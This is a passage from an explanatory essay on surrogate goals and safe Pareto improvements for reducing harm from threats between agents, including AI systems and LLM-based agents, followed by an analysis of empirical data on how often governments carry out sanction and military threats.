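Under Baumann's alternative, threats succeed and fail as often as before, but carrying out a failed threat hurts nobody. The target adopts a surrogate goal, something it previously had no interest in, and treats threats against it exactly as it treats threats against what it already values. Baumann's example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A threatener can then threaten to make the sphere unless the target pays. If the target refuses, the threatener makes the sphere instead of harming something the target originally valued.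 According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in 2017.

The table adds a surrogate threat to the threat game. It lists the target's payoff first, measured by the target's original goals, and then the threatener's. The threatener loses 0.9 by carrying out the surrogate threat, compared with 1 for the original threat.

| | No threat | Threat against what the target values | Threat against the surrogate goal |
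|---|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | 0, 0 | −4, 4 | −4, 4 |
| **Target refuses** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 | 0, −0.9 |

If the target is equally likely to give in to either threat, the threatener does slightly better by threatening the surrogate goal. If the target refuses one time in ten, for example, its average loss falls from 4.6 to 3.6, and the threatener's average gain rises from 3.5 to 3.51. The change benefits both even if neither knows how often the target will refuse.

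*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) builds a general theory on this last property. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as they would have been without it. In the paper's example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission of experts. By default, each commission chooses between sending an army to claim the desert and using the army only to defend its own borders. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war.

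The countries can instead give their commissions new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and each can claim the desert only by sending its country's leader. But each commission must treat two rival claims as though they were as bad as the war.

| | Payoffs by default | Payoffs the commissions are told to assume | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
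| Only the first claims it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second claims it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither claims it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that war is now harmless. In the equilibrium where each commission is indifferent between claiming the desert and not claiming it, each claims it one time in six, so they clash one time in 36. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.83 to 1. If the commissions were more reckless and clashed half the time, the countries would gain far more from the new instructions.

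Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's, because a country that raised an army while its neighbour had none would get 5 and leave the neighbour with −5. The argument also assumes that the commissions play games with the same structure in the same way, which seems reasonable for experts who care only about the payoffs they are given.

### Obstacles to surrogate goals

A threatener will threaten the surrogate goal only if it believes the target cares about that goal. Once the target cares, it has a reason to hide this, since revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start. If the threatener doesn't believe the announcement, it threatens what the target really values, and the target is no worse off than before.

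The threatener must also lose about as much by carrying out the surrogate threat as by carrying out the original. If it would lose more, it will stick to the original. If it would lose much less, more threateners will find threats worthwhile. Suppose a target gives in only one time in ten, and the threatener gains 4 when it does. A threatener that would lose 1 by following through can expect 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so it makes no threat. If it would lose only 0.1, it could expect 0.4 − 0.09 = 0.31, and it would threaten.

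No single surrogate suits every threatener. Making a platinum sphere is legal, unlike killing someone, but a threatener with no reputation to lose and no fear of the police may care little about that difference. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models threateners that know how much they would mind carrying out each threat, while the target does not. The target could lead more of them to threaten the surrogate by giving in less often to threats against its original goal. But *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) points out that this would also change how the target responded to a threatener that ignored the surrogate through incompetence, whose threats would do real harm if carried out.

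An agent that has come to care about platinum spheres has the same reason to protect that goal with a second surrogate, and then a third. Each has to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the one before, so the Effective Altruism Foundation warns that the target could give away much more than with one surrogate. Baumann proposes making the agent also value keeping its new goals, but it is unclear how to do this without blocking changes it might need for other reasons.

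When both sides have to take part, each may worry that the other will exploit the lower stakes. A country that knows a clash will be harmless has less reason to moderate its claims. DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to join only if joining does not lead their opponents to demand more. The agents also have to agree on which improvement to adopt, and if they insisted on different ones, they would be left without any.

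*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which agents avoid these problems. Each agent's program bargains as it would have anyway, but if the demands clash, it tries to renegotiate before anyone inflicts harm. It accepts only fallbacks that leave its opponent no better off than if the opponent had conceded everything at the start, so the opponent gains nothing by provoking a clash. Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, every agent prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. In the earlier game of Chicken over a prize worth 1, a clash would then leave each player with 0 instead of a loss of *L*.

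The result assumes that agents commit at the same time and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. It also assumes that agents do not expect opponents who stay out of the scheme to bargain harder against those who join. DiGiovanni says all three assumptions need more work. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) require less transparency and look for safe improvements based on promises that others can check only afterwards.

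Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether surrogate goals work with language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each containing an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business, and an equally expensive surrogate threat, such as burning $100. A model passes if it is as likely to give in to one as to the other. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Training a model to respond to both threats alike worked much better, as did splitting the task into three queries. The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Keeping the last query separate matters because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be more willing to refuse.

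The three-query method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. These tests cover only how the target behaves, so they do not show that a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it.

DiGiovanni expects capable AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default but worries that the systems or their developers will rule out these improvements by mistake. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal, and its opponents would have to keep threatening what it already valued.

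## What the record of real threats shows

Governments, which cannot read each other's source code, carry out a large share of the threats they make openly. The fullest data are on economic sanctions, where governments carried out nearly half of the threats that researchers could identify. That share depends on which threats one counts. Governments also often misjudge each other, so the share may be a poor guide to how agents who reason much better would behave.

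### Threats of economic sanctions

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) defines a sanction as any restriction that countries place on trade, aid or other economic dealings with another country to make it change its policies. Tariffs, asset freezes, travel bans and blockades all qualify if they serve that purpose. A threat need only raise the possibility of sanctions and identify the behaviour the threatening country objects to. A minister can make one in a speech, or a legislature by drafting a bill.

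Senders carried out about 46% of their threats. The data summary in *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) shows that 74.6% of these cases, or about 1,053, included a threat. In 567 of them the sender never went further, which leaves about 486 threats carried out. The paper says 60% of threatened cases ended in sanctions, but that figure is the share of all these cases in which senders imposed sanctions (845), and some of those sanctions came without any recorded threat.

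Smaller samples give similar results. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) used an earlier version of TIES with 664 threats from 1971 to 2000. Senders imposed sanctions 510 times, 178 of them without a prior threat, so they carried out 332 threats, exactly half. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) studied 625 threats that had all the data it needed, and senders carried out 285 of them, or 46%. All three samples come from the same collection, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

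Most of this harm was mild. Coders rated the expected losses as minor (1), major (2) or severe (3). In Walentek and colleagues' summary, the average was 1.25 for targets and 1.06 for senders. At least three-quarters of the rated cases therefore threatened the target with only minor losses, and in about 94% the sender also faced only minor losses. In the earlier models, threateners who lose little by following through have the least to lose by risking a refusal.

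The rate also depends on how the researchers divided events into cases. A threat against several countries counts as a separate case for each country. From 2000 to 2005, 71 of the 186 cases that did not concern trade came from a single American campaign to make members of the International Criminal Court exempt Americans from prosecution. A case ends if the sender says nothing about the threat for a year, and repeating the threat later starts a new case. A sender that repeats an empty threat every other year therefore lowers the share of threats that senders carry out.

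### Giving way before and after sanctions

According to the TIES project's description, its underlying model implies that sanctions capable of changing a target's behaviour would typically do so as threats, without ever being imposed. The data fit this only partly. If negotiated settlements count as successes, 576 cases succeeded. The target gave way or settled before the sender imposed anything in 262 of them, and afterwards in 314.

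Morgan (2025), in *Sanction threats*, writes that sanctions appear much more useful when one looks at threats. Whether the data support this depends on which threats are counted. Of the 567 cases that ended at the threat stage, 46% succeeded, compared with 37% of the 845 in which senders imposed sanctions. But the 567 exclude threats that failed and led to sanctions. Of all 1,053 threats, only 25% succeeded before sanctions began. These rates count as failures 388 cases that were unfinished or whose outcome the researchers could not determine.

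The 314 late successes are hard to explain if both sides knew everything relevant. A target that will eventually give way would do better to do so before it suffers. Refusing first makes sense only if the sender might relent, and many senders did. In Morgan and Kobayashi's sample, which does not count settlements as successes, 134 targets gave way to the threat at least partly and 491 did not. Of those 491, 206 (42%) escaped sanctions, some by settling. Of the 285 that suffered sanctions, 93 then gave way. Some of these 93 may have misjudged the sender, but others may have taken a reasonable gamble and lost.

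### Military demands

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another make some material change and threatened to use military force if it refused. It leaves out implicit demands, threats between states already at war, threats against rebels and terrorists, and threats meant only to deter.

Targets met the main substance of the demand voluntarily in 87 episodes, or 41%. In the other 123, they conceded only part of it or nothing. Challengers did not always respond with force. When Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, the United States and its allies drove it out. When Iran refused to release its American hostages in 1979, the American threat lapsed long before Iran let them go in 1981. Sechser coded whether each challenger used force and whether at least 100 people on the target's side died as a result, but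 the article gives no totals. We therefore know only that challengers carried out at most 59% of these threats after the target fell short of full compliance.

| Sample | Period | Explicit threats | Target gave way before the harm | Threatener carried out the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All TIES threats | 1945–2005 | about 1,053 | 262 (25%), including settlements | about 486 (46%) |
| Bapat and colleagues | 1971–2000 | 664 | – | 332 (50%) |
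| Morgan and Kobayashi | 1945–2005 | 625 | 134 (21%), including partial concessions | 285 (46%) |
| Sechser | 1918–2001 | 210 | 87 (41%), full compliance only | at most 123 (59%) |

Older collections would give different rates because they define a threat differently. Sechser criticises one for treating every war between states as a failed threat, including the 1973 surprise attack on Israel, which Egypt and Syria launched without first making a demand.

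Some challengers do not want the target to comply. Austria hoped Serbia would reject its ultimatum in July 1914, because a refusal would justify a war. Sechser kept possibly insincere threats in the dataset because targets often could not recognise them at the time. A challenger that used force after a demand like Austria's got what it wanted, so bargaining theory does not have to explain a failure on the challenger's side.

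Stronger challengers did worse. Those that outspent their targets militarily got full compliance in 36% of episodes, compared with 60% for the rest. States with nuclear weapons succeeded against states without them in only six of 33 episodes. Sechser has argued elsewhere that targets have an extra reason to stand firm against a powerful challenger, because their reputation matters more. A simpler explanation is that targets that fear a strong neighbour may give it what it wants before it makes any threat, so only the stubborn ones receive explicit threats.

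### The threats that nobody records

Political scientists call this a selection effect. An invented example shows how much it can matter. Suppose 1,000 governments are tempted to do something they know would bring sanctions. 800 refrain and never receive an explicit threat. The other 200 go ahead and receive one. Of those, 50 back down, 50 hold out until the sender drops the matter, and 100 suffer sanctions, and 30 of those 100 then give way.

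| What a researcher counts | Cases | Share in which the sender inflicts the harm | Share in which the target gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sanctions that senders imposed | 100 | 100% | 30% |
| All explicit threats | 200 | 50% | 40% |
| All threats, including unspoken ones | 1,000 | 10% | 88% |

The governments behave the same way in every row. TIES comes closest to the second row, so it probably overstates how often senders carry out their threats, counting both spoken and unspoken ones, and understates how often those threats work. Sechser's 41% is probably too low for the same reason.

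Imposed sanctions have a low success rate partly because the targets that were easiest to move already gave in when threatened. Bapat and colleagues describe how this can mislead researchers. If sanctions are especially damaging when an international institution organises them, many targets will give in as soon as the institution threatens sanctions, and only the most stubborn will suffer them. A researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions might then conclude that institutions make no difference.

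Other omissions may make the recorded share of threats carried out too low. Senders imposed 359 of the sanctions in TIES without any recorded threat, and Morgan and Kobayashi think the senders had probably made threats in private or in statements that the coders missed. If a threat had preceded every one of these sanctions, the share would rise from 46% to 60%. But private threats that worked would have left even less trace than private threats that failed, so the corrected figure could be higher or lower than 46%.

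Counting every standing threat would not solve the problem. Under American law, the United States in effect threatens any country that sponsors terrorism or tests a nuclear weapon with sanctions, and Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, suggest that such implicit threats may be the most effective of all. But most countries would not have done either even without the threat. Morgan and colleagues therefore count a country only once it has broken the condition, because treating all the others as successes would vastly overstate how well threats work. Filling in the bottom row of the table with real numbers would require knowing which governments were tempted.

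Deterrence in general has the same difficulty, because when a feared attack does not come, it is hard to tell whether the threat prevented it or the target never meant to attack. Sechser cites two studies in which threats to defend another country succeeded 59% and 50% of the time, somewhat more often than the military demands he studied. But successful demands are easier to identify, since few targets would have handed over territory without being asked.

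In some kinds of bargaining, it is easier to count the cases in which no threat was carried out. A wage contract expires on a known date, so one can count every negotiation, including those in which nobody mentions a strike. The two sides also meet again every few years and can learn a good deal about each other. The share of negotiations that lead to a strike would therefore be a better test of whether experience and information help prevent strikes than the share of strike threats that do. A kidnapper has to state the threat, so there are no unspoken threats to miss, but a family that pays quietly may never tell the police. Police records would then overstate how often hostages die.

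### Does uncertainty lead to follow-through?

If private information is an important reason threats get carried out, senders should follow through more often when they know less about the target. Spaniel and Smith (2015) tested this with the TIES data in *Sanctions, Uncertainty, and Leader Tenure*. In their model, a leader with a secure hold on power can resist sanctions, while an insecure one would rather concede. A sender that knows which kind of leader it faces has no need to impose sanctions, but when it doesn't know, an insecure leader has reason to feign strength. The sender may then impose sanctions on a leader who would have preferred to settle.

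Foreign governments know least about leaders who have recently taken office, especially in autocracies. Spaniel and Smith found that senders were more likely to carry out their threats against countries with newer leaders, and that the difference was greater for autocracies. The result held after they accounted for senders not choosing their targets at random.

Military disputes show a similar pattern. *Militarized Disputes, Uncertainty, and Leader Tenure* (Smith and Spaniel, 2019) estimates that crises involving new leaders are about 25% more likely to last a month than those involving more established ones.

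New leaders may also be less secure than old ones, or have more to gain from a reputation for toughness. Research on rival states from 1918 to 2007, described by Binghamton University, found that disputes were more likely to escalate under only some new leaders. In democracies, these were leaders from a different party than their predecessor, which fits the theory, since a change of party makes policy harder to predict. In autocracies, they were leaders closely tied to the previous regime. Foreign governments probably know more about such leaders than about outsiders, so ignorance alone does not explain the pattern well.

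Walentek and colleagues measured uncertainty by counting how many alliances separate the sender from the target, assuming that allies know each other's intentions better. When fewer alliances separated the two, threats worked better relative to imposed sanctions. This also fits the theory, although allies may give way to each other for reasons unrelated to information.

Morgan and Kobayashi's test is the least favourable. They used a model in which the sender does not know whether the target is weak and would give in once sanctions began, or tough and would never give in. A weak target may refuse at first, hoping the sender will think it is tough.

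Suppose a weak target gains 4 if it refuses and the sender relents, loses 4 if it gives in only after the sender imposes sanctions, and gets 0 if it gives in at once. The target is then indifferent between bluffing and giving in at once when the sender follows through half the time. If sanctions would lose it 12 instead, that rate falls to one time in four. The sender therefore imposes sanctions less often in equilibrium when they would hurt the target more. It has good reason to relent more often in that case, because a target that defies a very damaging threat is probably tough.

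In the data, senders followed through more often when sanctions would hurt the target more. None of the model's five other predictions, about how the sender's losses and the importance of the issue affect each stage, held up consistently. Morgan and Kobayashi concluded that the data gave "essentially no support" to the hypotheses, and that senders and targets seem to pay little attention to each other.

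They suggest that the theory is wrong about what sanctions do. A government imposes sanctions by ordering firms to stop trading, and the firms may evade the order or find new partners. The target then loses most at the beginning, while its firms adjust, and gains little by giving in later. Such a target might prefer conceding to being sanctioned, yet see no reason to concede once most of the harm is done. It might also refuse at first because it does not know how strictly the sender will enforce the rules.

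If that is right, uncertainty still matters, but it concerns enforcement as well as the target's toughness. The test is also weaker evidence about private information in general than Morgan and Kobayashi suggest. They rated expected losses as either minor or not and inferred each issue's importance from its subject, but they did not measure how uncertain each sender was. The prediction that failed most clearly applies only if the sender is free to relent and therefore follows through at random. A sender that had bound itself would impose sanctions after every refusal, however much they hurt.

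Bapat and colleagues ran more than 260,000 regressions with different combinations of 18 factors, and found that threats of severe or major losses were consistently more likely to succeed. But Morgan and Kobayashi found that when such threats fail, senders are more likely to carry them out. Larger threats could therefore have led to either more or less harm overall.

### From governments to more rational agents

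Better reasoning and better information would remove some of this harm:

- A threatener that estimated the target's losses correctly would make fewer demands that the target was bound to refuse.
- A target that judged the threatener correctly would not hold out against one that was certain to follow through.
- Agents that could observe how secure a new leader was, or how strictly a sender would enforce its sanctions, would have less to find out by fighting. Spaniel and Smith's results suggest that this is a real part of the total, though not how large a part.

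Other causes would remain:

- Agents with private motives would still have reason to hide them. A better reasoner is also better at seeing when a bluff is worthwhile.
- Two agents that bound themselves without seeing each other's commitments could still clash.
- A threatener would still gain by punishing one target in front of others. Felbermayr and colleagues argue that senders must impose sanctions on defiant targets with some regularity to keep their threats credible, and that even failed sanctions help them in this way.

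Players in laboratory experiments fight less as they come to understand the game, but some keep fighting even when they know all the payoffs. Evidence from people therefore doesn't settle how much fighting would remain if players were fully rational.

Greater rationality could also raise the share of threats carried out. Many of the threats in TIES were empty, and the sender quietly dropped them when the target refused. Rational agents would have little reason to make threats that nobody believed, and those that had bound themselves would not relent. If every sender in Morgan and Kobayashi's sample had followed through after a refusal, and the targets had behaved the same way, the share could have been as high as 79% instead of 46%. But more targets would have given in to senders that never relented. How many more depends on what they stood to lose, and the number can't be estimated from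 this data because the senders did relent.

For these reasons, we can't take a single rate from governments and apply it to other agents. Suppose threateners carry out 46 of every 100 threats, 23 of them because they misjudged the target. If they stopped making this mistake, they might drop those 23 threats, leaving 23 carried out of 77, or about 30%. Or they might ask for less and get it, leaving 23 of 100. They might also find threats so much more profitable that they made ten times as many. Even if they then carried out only one in ten, they would inflict harm 100 times instead of 46.

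The rates in TIES also come mostly from mild threats, so they are weak evidence of how often agents would carry out threats that could devastate both sides.
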